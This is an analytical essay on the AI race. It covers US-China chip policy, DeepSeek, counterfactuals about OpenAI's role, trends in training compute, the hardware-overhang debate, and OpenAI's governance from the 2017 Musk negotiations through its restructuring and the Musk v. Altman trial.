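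Governments shaped the race as well as companies. In October 2022, the United States restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. Lu cites a WIRED investigation that traced these export controls to officials with backgrounds in security research, including Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford. Open Philanthropy, the foundation that had given OpenAI $30 million, funded two of the institutions that shaped the Biden administration's thinking. As with the founding of the labs, people who feared AI helped create the competition around it. Open Philanthropy is also the main funder of Transformer, which reported the foundation's role despite having an incentive to leave it out.

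### "Winning the Race" and DeepSeek

The Trump administration made the contest official policy in July 2025 with an AI Action Plan titled "Winning the Race". The plan says the United States is in a race for "global dominance", compares it to the space race, and calls for removing "red tape". *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

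The Biden and Trump administrations defined winning differently, which makes it hard to call the competition a race to AGI. Several of Biden's officials wanted to keep China from reaching AGI first, so they restricted its access to chips. Trump's advisers disagreed about whether AGI was close. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology, which is a reason to sell chips to China. The Trump administration decided to let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip there, and Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes the anger of Washington's security experts.

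DeepSeek is the best evidence for defenders of racing. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. Four months later DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released R1, which used the same approach. Abiri (2025) reports in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months. These results showed that Chinese labs could compete.

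Sacks said R1 showed that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's executive order on AI, which had imposed basic safety reporting on developers. Trump had revoked the order the same day R1 came out, so R1 was a new justification for a decision the administration had already made.

DeepSeek's success also weakens the case for racing. If a competitor can catch up in four months, a lead is worth less than defenders of racing claim. The law professors Arbel and Tokson argue that American progress speeds up Chinese progress, because the leader shows which methods work. Anthropic says that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models and train their own models on the answers. If Chinese labs depend this much on American ones, an American slowdown would probably slow them too.

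Defenders can reply that this calls for better security and stricter export controls, and that even a short lead would be decisive if AI began to improve itself. Arbel and Tokson doubt that self-improvement would be fast enough, since it would still need chips, factories and electricity. Neither side can settle this from DeepSeek's record, because people still did most of the research during that period.

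### How the two countries compare

China is much closer to the United States in the quality of its models than in computing power. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that American models have a clear lead in 2026 and that Chinese labs are short of chips and capital. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a total of $650 billion in 2026, or about $160 billion each. The American figures cover all capital spending, so the comparison exaggerates the gap, but the gap is still very large.

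Brookings attributes the shortage of computing power partly to American export controls. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how Chinese companies responded to the controls with efficient models, better software and chips that complied with the restrictions.

American companies spend so much more than Chinese ones that competition with China is unlikely to explain the size of their budgets. Microsoft needs something like $80 billion a year to keep up with Alphabet and Amazon, which is more than it would need to stay ahead of a Chinese company that invests $18 billion.

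### Which came first

OpenAI's founders set out to beat DeepMind in 2015, two years before China's national AI plan. The labs' progress seems to have helped prompt that plan. *Artificial Intelligence & Future Warfare* describes the victory of DeepMind's AlphaGo program as a catalyst for it and as China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957. The White House's AI initiative and the Pentagon's AI strategy came later, in 2019, the year Microsoft invested in OpenAI because of Google. Chinese organisations did not train language models as large as GPT-3 until 2021.

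Even supporters of the US–China contest date its start to after the labs had begun competing. *Winning the Defining Contest* (Williams, 2025) dates the new era of competition between the two countries to the last months of 2022, when the export controls and ChatGPT arrived within weeks of each other. The labs had already been competing for seven years.

National rivalry therefore did not start the race among the labs. In July 2017 it gave OpenAI's founders another reason for a change they already wanted. From 2018 companies used it to argue against regulation, and by 2025 it had become the government's main reason for not regulating them. How much faster the labs moved as a result is uncertain, because they had strong commercial reasons to hurry and faced few rules.

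Talk of a race has since become partly true, because each side now changes its plans for chips and models in response to the other. The United States restricted chip exports because of China, and Chinese companies changed how they built models because of the restrictions. Meta reportedly set up engineering "war rooms" to work out how DeepSeek had built R1. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, the success of Chinese models that anyone can download led American companies, including OpenAI, to reconsider what they release.

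The race between governments to reach AGI is still mostly one-sided. American officials and executives have cited a Chinese drive for AGI that China's government has not announced or visibly funded. Arbel and Tokson warn that this could change through a security dilemma, in which each country sees the other's defensive steps as threats and responds to them. If Beijing concluded that Washington meant to use AGI to dominate China, it would have a good reason to start its own project. "Winning the Race" is public, and Beijing could read it as evidence of that aim.

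## Whether the race would have happened without OpenAI

Rivalry between governments came too late to start the race. The remaining accounts differ most over OpenAI's role. According to the scaling account, some company was going to build a huge model, and OpenAI just happened to do it first. Hao's account implies that the field might have kept a slower pace without OpenAI.

### When the race started

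Writers usually choose one of four starting dates. The test for each is whether competitors then changed pace in response to one another.

Huxiu's *DeepMind往事* (2026), a Chinese retelling of Mallaby's biography, links the sale of DeepMind to Google in January 2014 to the creation of Facebook's AI laboratory. After Hassabis turned down Zuckerberg, Zuckerberg quickly recruited Yann LeCun to lead a competing group. Facebook announced the laboratory in December 2013, a few weeks before the sale, so losing the bid must have prompted it. Musk also reacted to the sale, but he didn't help found OpenAI until almost two years later. There is no sign that Google or DeepMind then sped up because of either man. A race for researchers had already started with the 2012 auction for Hinton's team.

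When OpenAI launched in December 2015, it raised its salaries within a day because of DeepMind's job offers, which DeepMind had reportedly made because of OpenAI. This was another race for researchers. DeepMind kept working on games, and nothing in the public record shows that it changed its research plans.

According to Huxiu, DeepMind had begun a language-model project in 2020 and was aiming for 64 billion parameters when OpenAI introduced GPT-3, with 175 billion, that May. Huxiu reports that GPT-3 provoked Hassabis, and DeepMind raised its target to 280 billion. Import AI (2021), a newsletter by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, also called the resulting model, Gopher, DeepMind's response to GPT-3.

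**ChatGPT, November 2022.** Google reorganised its work within weeks, and by February 2023 Google and Microsoft were openly responding to each other's products.

The race to build the largest language model probably began in 2020. Google's BERT had persuaded Microsoft to invest in OpenAI in 2019, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 on Microsoft's computers. DeepMind, which belonged to Google's parent company, then more than quadrupled the size of its planned model. Each side had changed its plans because of the other. The evidence is weakest for the size of DeepMind's increase, because the figure of 64 billion parameters used to calculate it comes from a second-hand account of a book that relies heavily on interviews given after ChatGPT's release. ChatGPT later started a second race, for customers.

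### Three claims about a world without OpenAI

People who say that OpenAI caused the race may mean any of these:

1. Without OpenAI there would have been no race.
2. The same race would have started later.
3. A similar race would have had different participants, who might have been more or less cautious.

The first claim is false if at least two other organisations had the means and a reason to compete. Testing the second requires estimating how long they would have taken without OpenAI's example. The best evidence for the third is how the others behaved before OpenAI forced them to respond.

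### How close the others were

This table compares GPT-3 with some of the main competing models. The lag is the number of calendar months after May 2020, when OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper.

| Model | Maker | Parameters | Announced | Lag behind GPT-3 | Could the public use it at first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meena | Google | 2.6 billion | January 2020 | 4 months earlier | No |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | May 2020 | – | By invitation, from June 2020 |
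| PanGu-α | Huawei and partners, China | 200 billion | April 2021 | 11 months | Not at full size |
| LaMDA | Google | 137 billion | May 2021 | 12 months | No |
| HyperCLOVA | Naver, South Korea | 204 billion | May 2021 | 12 months | Not directly |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs, Israel | 178 billion | August 2021 | 15 months | Yes, through an API |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 billion | October 2021 | 17 months | No |
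| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | December 2021 | 19 months | No |
| PaLM | Google | 540 billion | April 2022 | 23 months | No |
| OPT | Meta | 175 billion | May 2022 | 24 months | Researchers, on request |

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced Wu Dao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters, in June 2021. It doesn't belong in the table because it used only a fraction of its parameters on each word, so its size is not comparable with the other models'.

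The announcement dates make DeepMind look slower than it was. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) reports that DeepMind trained Gopher for 920 hours in November and December 2020. DeepMind had a model larger than GPT-3 about seven months after the GPT-3 paper, but did not announce it until 8 December 2021. Training took about 6.3 × 10²³ operations, twice as many as for GPT-3, although some were repeated to save memory. Gopher beat the best earlier language models on about 81 per cent of the tasks where a comparison was possible. Fortune (2021) noted that it was especially good at specialised questions in science and the humanities. DeepMind wrote in Gopher's documentation, "We will not make this model available publicly."

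Other labs could clearly build such models. But every competitor in the table except Meena appeared after GPT-3, when its makers already knew that a model of that size would work. The lags measure how long other labs took to follow OpenAI, and a lab that had to find out for itself that such a model would work might have taken much longer.

Models from before May 2020 are better evidence of what would have happened without GPT-3. Google's T5 had 11 billion parameters, and a version of Nvidia's Megatron had 8.3 billion. Turing-NLG, which Microsoft announced in February 2020, had 17 billion, 50 times as many as the BERT model Google had published 16 months earlier. If the other companies had kept up this pace, they would have reached GPT-3's size around the end of 2020. This projection is uncertain because the Nvidia and Microsoft models followed the approach of OpenAI's GPT-2, and nobody outside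 OpenAI is known to have planned a tenfold jump.

DeepMind's original target of 64 billion parameters suggests that the first very large model would have been smaller without OpenAI. It would have been a little over a third of GPT-3's size, and under the 2020 scaling law its loss would have been about 8 per cent higher than GPT-3's. That might have been good enough to persuade DeepMind and others to build a larger one.

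The claim that the race would not have happened without OpenAI is hard to defend. By early 2020, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were all building larger language models. Google and Microsoft already competed in search and cloud computing, so they had a commercial reason to race as well as the means.

### What OpenAI changed

Without OpenAI, DeepMind might have taken much longer to turn to language. In its founding business plan, DeepMind dismissed the idea "that language is intelligence expressed" as mistaken. In an extract from Mallaby's book in UX Magazine, Hassabis gives two reasons for his doubts. One was the grounding problem, the difficulty of connecting words to the things they describe. He thought someone could read all of Wikipedia and still not know what it feels like to lift a glass. The other was that human behaviour seemed too varied for any collection of text to cover.

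Hassabis now thinks he misjudged both. People who rate a model's answers have experience of the world, and the model learns from their judgements. The roughly 14 trillion words on the internet turned out to cover most human behaviour. He calls language models "unreasonably effective". He gave these explanations after ChatGPT had proved him wrong, but the business plan shows that he had doubts before the argument was settled.

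Even DeepMind's plan for a smaller model was partly due to OpenAI. Huxiu recounts that an OpenAI researcher joined DeepMind in the autumn of 2019, when DeepMind was still busy with the video game StarCraft. The researcher wanted to warn Hassabis about language models but could not reveal that OpenAI was working on one ten times larger than GPT-2, so the researcher sent him a published essay called "Language Is Enough". If the story is accurate, neither that warning nor GPT-3 would have existed without OpenAI.

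Without OpenAI, some researchers would also have worked elsewhere. Sutskever and Dario Amodei were both at Google before they joined OpenAI, and both became strong advocates of scaling. Had they stayed, Google might have built something like GPT-3 earlier, or its managers might have refused to pay for it. Anthropic and xAI would probably not exist in anything like their present form, since people who had left OpenAI founded both. Microsoft would have needed another partner or, as Gates wanted, its own models.

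Caution is harder to assess, because a lab can be careful about releasing a model and still hurry to train a bigger one. Google and DeepMind kept their chatbots private before ChatGPT, and the LessWrong *Book review* describes such caution as the general policy of AI companies at the time. It adds that OpenAI hurried ChatGPT out because of a false rumour about an Anthropic chatbot. So the labs' caution ended partly because of a mistake about a competitor, and that mistake might never have happened without OpenAI.

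But this restraint was unlikely to last much longer. Character.AI, which Shazeer and De Freitas started after leaving Google, opened a chatbot to the public in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT. AI21 Labs had been selling access to Jurassic-1 for a year. Neither company had a search business to protect. Someone would probably have released a popular chatbot within a year or two, though perhaps one that worried Google less than ChatGPT did.

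The second and third claims are both plausible and compatible with each other. Without OpenAI, very large language models would probably have arrived a year or two later, with Google in front and no Anthropic. That estimate is a judgement based on plans from early 2020, and it could be too short given DeepMind's doubts. Christiano and Habryka gave much shorter estimates, but only for ChatGPT's effect on when AGI would arrive.

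### Did training compute grow faster?

If competition made labs spend more on their largest models, the compute used to train those models should have started to grow faster once it began. Several studies have measured this growth, but they chose their models differently. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI progress, defines a frontier model as one that ranked in the top ten by training compute when it appeared.

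| Systems measured | Period | Growth in training compute per year |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known results that used a lot of compute (OpenAI) | 2012–2017 | About 10 times |
| Ordinary systems (Sevilla and colleagues) | 2010–2022 | About 4 times |
| Unusually large systems (Sevilla and colleagues) | Late 2015–2022 | About 2 times |
| Frontier models (Epoch AI) | 2010–June 2020 | 6.9 times |
| Frontier models (Epoch AI) | After 2018 | 4.2 times |
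| Frontier language models (Epoch AI) | Since 2020 | 5 times |

The first row comes from OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, also known as "AI and Compute". It found that training compute had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing 300,000-fold in all. So rapid growth had begun three years before OpenAI existed.

The compute used by some AI systems jumped in 2015, but OpenAI did not cause the jump. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) identifies, among 123 notable systems, a new group starting late that year that needed 10 to 100 times more compute than the rest. The first was DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the European Go champion in October 2015, two months before OpenAI's launch. Sevilla and colleagues think large corporate budgets made the jump possible. However, they sorted the systems partly by judgement, and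 when they count only record-setting models, compute grew equally fast before and after September 2015.

Growth in training compute also did not speed up in 2020. Sevilla and colleagues cite a calculation that GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program from 2017. Language models had been growing faster than other systems because they started from a low base. Epoch AI estimates that they caught up with the largest systems of any kind around the middle of 2020, and that their growth then slowed. Language models began to receive the largest budgets with GPT-3.

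ChatGPT had no clear effect on the size of the largest training runs either. Epoch AI calculated that if compute had grown fourfold each year from GPT-3, the largest model would have used 1 × 10²⁵ operations in March 2023 and 4 × 10²⁵ in December 2023. It estimates that the actual models, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, used 2 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) still gives a growth rate of five times a year since 2020.

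The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Companies use these chips both to train models and to serve customers. A new Nvidia chip also contributed to the 2023 growth, but the timing fits the view that ChatGPT mainly enlarged the commercial race.

### What an unbroken trend can show

The steady trend is evidence that OpenAI's founding, GPT-3 and ChatGPT did not make the largest models grow much faster than before, but it does not show that the growth would have continued without them. Epoch AI attributes most of the growth since 2010 to higher spending, so somebody had to decide every year to spend more. OpenAI may have helped keep the trend going, since GPT-3 and GPT-4 are among the models that make it up. Fletcher and Khan similarly warn against assuming that today's AI industry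 was inevitable.

The trend is also too rough to reveal a short delay. If compute grows fivefold each year, a model that arrives six months late falls below the trend line by a factor of about 2.2. That is within the margin of error OpenAI aimed for in its estimates, a factor of two or three. A two-year delay would put a model below the line by a factor of 25, which should be visible, but nobody can observe a world without OpenAI.

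When OpenAI extended its data on training compute back to 1959, it found that the booms and collapses in enthusiasm for AI had barely affected how much was used. If the collapses had so little effect, a new lab might not have had much either.

Compute also doesn't measure everything that changed. Baciak and colleagues argue that AI develops in sudden jumps, and date two of them to GPT-3 and ChatGPT. They define a jump by how quickly the mix of models in use changes, so compute could grow smoothly even as the market changed within weeks.

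### The hardware overhang

Even if OpenAI made the race start sooner, a later race might have caught up by using a hardware overhang, the unused computing power that worried Christiano and others at OpenAI. After a five-year halt, for example, labs might skip several model sizes at once. Defenders of faster development conclude that delay gains less time than it seems to.

The size of the jump depends on which trends continue during the delay. Epoch AI finds that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 per cent more performance each year since 2023. At that rate, the same budget would buy 2.2 times as much compute after two years, while frontier training compute would grow 25-fold at its recent rate. Cheaper chips alone would therefore recover only a small part of the lost growth. The rest would require larger budgets or a stock of chips that companies had bought for other work.

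Critics expect a pause to reduce that stock. *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, a LessWrong essay, argues that if companies couldn't train larger models, they would invest less in chips, factories and research, and fewer people would enter the field. These shortages would limit growth after the pause. *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (Heninger, 2023) found no precedent for such a jump. A reader replied on the blog of AI Impacts, a research group, that progress in most technologies depends on research into the technology itself, whereas progress in AI may depend mainly on compute, which gets cheaper for other reasons.

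Researchers also dispute whether a fast recovery would be more dangerous. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a future lab whose supply of chips keeps growing during a pause, so it reaches each later level of ability with more compute. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) finds that a pause adds time at one level, but the lab then passes through later levels faster and is exposed to the dangers of each for less time. For example, ten months at a 1 per cent monthly risk are about as dangerous as five months at 2 per cent. If doubling the speed raises the monthly risk to 3 per cent, the faster route is worse. This overhang of compute therefore makes the later levels more dangerous overall only if monthly risk rises more than in proportion to speed. A pause can still be worthwhile if researchers use it to learn how to make AI safer.

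Others reject the argument as a reason to race. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, part of the online material for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls it "a pretty bad argument". Yudkowsky and Soares think researchers know too little about how to align AI for a gradual approach to make racing safe.

Early deep learning may have had a small overhang of unused computing power. Epoch AI suggests, without much confidence, that experiments before 2018 were small compared with the computing power available, so labs could grow their models very quickly by using more of the chips they already had. Training runs beyond about 10²² operations needed large dedicated clusters, and growth slowed. GPT-3 used about 30 times that many operations, so most latecomers could not have matched it just by borrowing idle machines.

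Google was an exception because in late 2020 it could give DeepMind 4,096 of its own chips for the 38 days it took to train Gopher. If Google had decided to build such a model two years later, it would have needed time to prepare the text and the software, but the training could have taken little more than a month.

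## Whether the founding missions held once money was needed

Google could give DeepMind thousands of its own chips, but OpenAI had to raise money from outsiders, who wanted something in return. Its founders had said in 2015 that they would work without needing a financial return, but less than two years later they were bargaining over who would own a for-profit OpenAI. Musk and other critics call what followed a betrayal, while OpenAI says it was the only way to pay for the mission. It may also be that the mission was too vague for anyone to violate.

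### The fight over control, 2017 and 2018

By July 2017 Musk, Brockman and Sutskever all thought OpenAI might have to become a company to pay for its hardware. On 11 August, the night OpenAI's program beat the best one-on-one Dota players, Musk wrote that it was "time to make the next step" and called the win "the triggering event". OpenAI later published many of the messages from the next six weeks of bargaining.

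On 4 September Zilis wrote that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about holding 50 to 60 per cent of the shares. Musk also insisted on being chief executive. On 13 September he proposed a board on which he could appoint four directors, with three more seats for Brockman, Sutskever and Altman. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that "this will change quickly". He expected the board to grow to twelve or sixteen people, and with sixteen members he would have a quarter of the votes.

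Musk's rule for adding directors made that promise hard to rely on. All but one of the existing directors would have to approve a new one. On a board of seven, any two members could block an appointment, so Musk's four directors could have kept their majority for as long as he liked. Two days later, his wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies to become the new company.

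Brockman and Sutskever stopped the deal on 20 September, the day after they had considered a final commitment. In an email headed "Honest Thoughts", they told Musk that the structure offered him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he didn't want such control, but he had also said he needed to be chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, even though he hated the job. Musk had told them that their greatest power was their ability to leave. They disagreed, because a company close to AGI would matter more than anyone who walked out of it. They wrote that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", so it should not adopt a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose.

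They criticized Altman and themselves almost as harshly. They could not understand why Altman cared so much about the title of chief executive, and asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it fitted his political goals. But they credited him with holding firm over control of AGI when they had been ready to ignore the question. They admitted that the prospect of making money in two or three years had driven their decisions.

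Musk answered nine minutes later, "Guys, I've had enough," and refused to fund OpenAI until they firmly committed to staying. Altman replied that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!"

Brockman and Sutskever's email shows that they had come close to accepting Musk's terms. In private notes from that November, released through the lawsuit, Brockman wrote that it would be wrong to take the non-profit from Musk and convert it without him.

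The founders kept looking for money. They considered an initial coin offering, a public sale of a new cryptocurrency, but Musk refused to support it because he thought it would ruin their credibility. OpenAI says he then proposed moving the lab into Tesla, his car company, with an immediate budget of $1 billion that would grow exponentially. Musk's email of 31 January 2018 was less one-sided than OpenAI's summary. He named two possible paths: a major expansion of OpenAI funded by donations and a major expansion of Tesla's AI work, "perhaps both simultaneously". But the next day he wrote that only Tesla could hope to rival Google.

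Brockman replied to the January email that night. He wrote that OpenAI's "biggest tool is the moral high ground", and that to keep it the lab should try its best to remain a non-profit and put more effort into safety. He said that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies" and that OpenAI was "not willing to destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race". He also reported that the people he had approached had some appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing, so he knew staying a non-profit would be expensive.

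Musk left the board in February and publicly gave Tesla's AI work as the reason. On 26 December he told the others that, without a dramatic change in execution and resources, OpenAI's chance of being relevant beside DeepMind and Google was "0%. Not 1%." He said it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". Less than three months later, OpenAI announced a structure designed to raise billions. It had sent Musk the announcement in advance, and his only comment was to ask that it make clear he had no financial interest in the for-profit arm.

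### What the Charter promised

In April 2018, two months after Musk's departure, OpenAI published a Charter. It gives the mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and says OpenAI would consider this fulfilled if its work helped someone else to do it. The commitments come under four headings:

- Under "Broadly distributed benefits", OpenAI promises to use any influence it has over AGI for everyone's benefit and to avoid uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". It says its main duty is to humanity. It expects to need a lot of money and promises to minimise conflicts of interest among employees and other stakeholders.
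- Under "Long-term safety", OpenAI promises to do the research needed to make AGI safe and to encourage others to use it. It also worries that the last stage of development could become a race with no time for precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project".
- Under "Technical leadership", OpenAI says it must be at the cutting edge of AI, because advocating good policy and safety would not be enough.
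- Under "Cooperative orientation", OpenAI promises to work with other institutions and provide public goods. It was then publishing most of its research but expected to publish less for reasons of safety and security.

The promise to stop and assist is the most unusual of these, and probably nothing could trigger it. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a rival having a "better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI would also have to judge that the rival was careful and had good values, and the rival would have to accept its help.

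OpenAI's goal of technical leadership also makes the trigger unlikely, because no other project will be clearly ahead while OpenAI is at the cutting edge. If OpenAI gave a rival a 60 per cent chance of building AGI within two years and itself 55 per cent, the rival would pass the better-than-even test, but OpenAI could still finish first. The Charter has no rule for a near tie, which is when both labs have the most reason to skip precautions. The promise applies most clearly once OpenAI has fallen well behind, when it would lose little by giving up and its help would be worth less.

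In 2018, DeepMind was the most likely leader. Two of OpenAI's founders had recently written that DeepMind's chief executive might create an AGI dictatorship, so they would probably not have judged the lab value-aligned. Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI, later became a more plausible candidate.

OpenAI nevertheless used the promise to reassure the public. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, cited it alongside the limit on investors' returns as a way of aligning the company's incentives with a good outcome. The promise doesn't appear in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which replaced it as a guide to the company's thinking. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before it goes further. Unlike the Charter's promise, this could apply to labs that are level with one another,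 but it doesn't commit OpenAI to stopping at any particular point. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* notes that the new principles also put more emphasis on the economic benefits of AI. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026.

### How the profit cap worked

On 11 March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced its capped-profit company. Investors and employees could earn a return capped at a fixed multiple of what they had put in, and the non-profit would own everything above the cap. The first investors' cap was 100 times their investment.

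TechCrunch gave the example of a $10 million investment, which would reach the cap only after earning $1 billion. If it earned $4 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the non-profit would get $3 billion. If it earned $900 million, the non-profit would get nothing.

OpenAI's growth has made the 100-fold cap on returns look less generous than it did in 2019, when many readers thought it was no limit at all. If the first investors bought in when OpenAI was worth $3 billion, their stakes would have grown 284-fold by March 2026, when it was valued at $852 billion, ignoring the shares it sold to others in between. The cap would have sent almost two-thirds of that value to the non-profit.

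OpenAI negotiated the caps for later investors one by one. Altman said in 2021 that the multiple was down to "single digits", according to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*. The Economist reported in 2023 that the caps would rise by 20 per cent a year from 2025, which would double them in less than four years.

The announcement also said that the non-profit's board governed the company and that only a minority of directors could hold financial stakes. Only directors without stakes could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors and employees acknowledged in writing that the duty to the Charter came first, even if they lost everything they had invested. In 2022 Altman wrote that the board could also cancel all equity if safety required it.

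OpenAI said its daily work would not change. It was focusing "exclusively" on new technology, not commercial products, and hoped to work out how to earn a return only after creating safe AGI. Fifteen months later, it began selling access to GPT-3.

### The dismissal and return of Altman, November 2023

On 17 November 2023, the non-profit's board used its power to dismiss Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Sutskever and three outside directors, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, made the decision. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company. They gave staff and investors almost no further explanation.

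More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. The signers included Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman. Microsoft offered them all jobs. It already had a licence to OpenAI's models and supplied the computers that ran them, so most of the lab could have moved there and continued its work. Many employees also stood to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and they would have lost that chance if the company collapsed. Altman returned within five days, and Toner and McCauley left the board.

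While Altman was out, OpenAI met Anthropic to discuss a merger, according to Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost*. Dario Amodei reportedly turned the idea down. Joining a safety-minded competitor is roughly what the Charter describes, but the directors had also lost their chief executive and were about to lose their staff, and nothing in the public record shows that they were invoking the Charter.

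Toner later said that Altman had withheld information from the board, which learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. A law firm hired by the new board concluded in 2024 that the old one had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Under either account, the 2019 structure let the directors dismiss the chief executive, but they could not make the researchers stay or find another supplier of computing power. In 2017 Brockman and Sutskever had expected the ability to leave to matter little once OpenAI was on track to AGI, but in 2023 it mattered a great deal because so many people were prepared to leave together and had somewhere to go.

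### From capped profits to ordinary shares

OpenAI's next plan would have removed the non-profit from oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is registered, and California, where it operates, had the power to challenge the plan. In May 2025 OpenAI said the non-profit would stay in control, and on 28 October it completed a different restructuring.

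The capped-profit company became a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, can appoint and remove the corporation's directors. The shares were divided as follows, though later investments have reduced the two largest holdings.

| Shareholder | October 2025 | Approximate value then | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | $130 billion | 22.5% |
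| Microsoft | 27% | $135 billion | 23.3% |
| Employees and other investors | 47% | $235 billion | 54.2% |

OpenAI's chairman, Taylor (2025), wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the change made the Foundation one of the best-resourced philanthropic organisations ever. The Foundation will also receive more shares if the company reaches a certain value.

Whether the non-profit got a good deal depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Suppose the old caps had limited investors and employees to $1 trillion in total, with everything beyond that going to the non-profit. If OpenAI paid out $500 billion, the non-profit would have received nothing under the caps but would get $130 billion with its 26 per cent share. If OpenAI paid out $5 trillion, the non-profit would have received $4 trillion under the caps but would now get $1.3 trillion. It would get the same amount either way if the payout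 were about $1.35 trillion. OpenAI never published the total of its caps, so the real figure may be quite different. But the caps were meant for the case in which AGI produced enormous wealth, and in that case the new arrangement gives the non-profit much less.

Microsoft's earlier agreements with OpenAI covered only technology that fell short of AGI. Fortune (2025) reports that under the new agreement Microsoft keeps access to OpenAI's technology until 2032, including AGI models once an independent panel has verified them. This is hard to reconcile with the Charter's promise not to concentrate power unduly.

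The attorneys general attached conditions. Under the California Department of Justice's (2025) memorandum with OpenAI, the non-profit keeps control of the new corporation. A safety committee on the non-profit's board can stop the release of a product. Within a year, at least two of the non-profit's directors must not also sit on the corporation's board. The others can serve on both, in which case they supervise themselves. Weissman, a critic quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), called the non-profit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The non-profit tried to do so once, in November 2023, and failed, which supports Weissman's conclusion better than the reason he gave.

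The mission statement in OpenAI's tax filings changed too. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, links the loss of the word "safely" to the restructuring. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, found that in 2024 OpenAI cut the statement to a single sentence about AGI benefiting all of humanity. That sentence closely follows the 2018 Charter, which covers safety in a separate section, so the deletion is weaker evidence that OpenAI changed its views on safety than the headline suggests, though it did remove safety from the purpose OpenAI reports to the tax authorities.

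### Musk v. Altman

Musk's lawsuit accused OpenAI, Altman and Brockman of unjust enrichment and of breach of charitable trust, which means using a charity's assets for something other than its promised purpose. It also named Microsoft as a defendant. In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to dismiss the charitable-trust claim, though she thought the evidence unclear, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. Musk dropped his fraud claims days before the trial began, according to Mekelburg and Burnson's *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial* (2026). He asked that any damages go to OpenAI's charity and that the court remove Altman from its board.

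The judge split the case into a liability phase and, if needed, a remedies phase. Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial* reports that she gave the jury only an advisory role. She also excluded existential risk, the danger that AI could wipe out humanity, from the trial. The court therefore heard a lot about who owned what but very little about whether OpenAI had become less safe, even though safety was half of its founding purpose.

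Musk testified for three days and said the case was simple, because "it's not OK to steal a charity." Altman testified that the founders had not wanted AGI "under the control of any one person, no matter how good their intents are", and that Musk had abandoned them and jeopardised the mission. Brockman revealed that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion. Nadella said Musk had never complained to him about Microsoft's investments. Toner and McCauley described the decision to dismiss Altman. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) summarises most of this testimony.

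OpenAI's side argued that nobody had promised to keep it a non-profit forever and that Musk's donations came without conditions. They also said Musk wanted to help xAI and had himself done what he accused them of doing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. The 2017 messages support the last claim. Musk had demanded a majority of a for-profit OpenAI and had a company registered for it.

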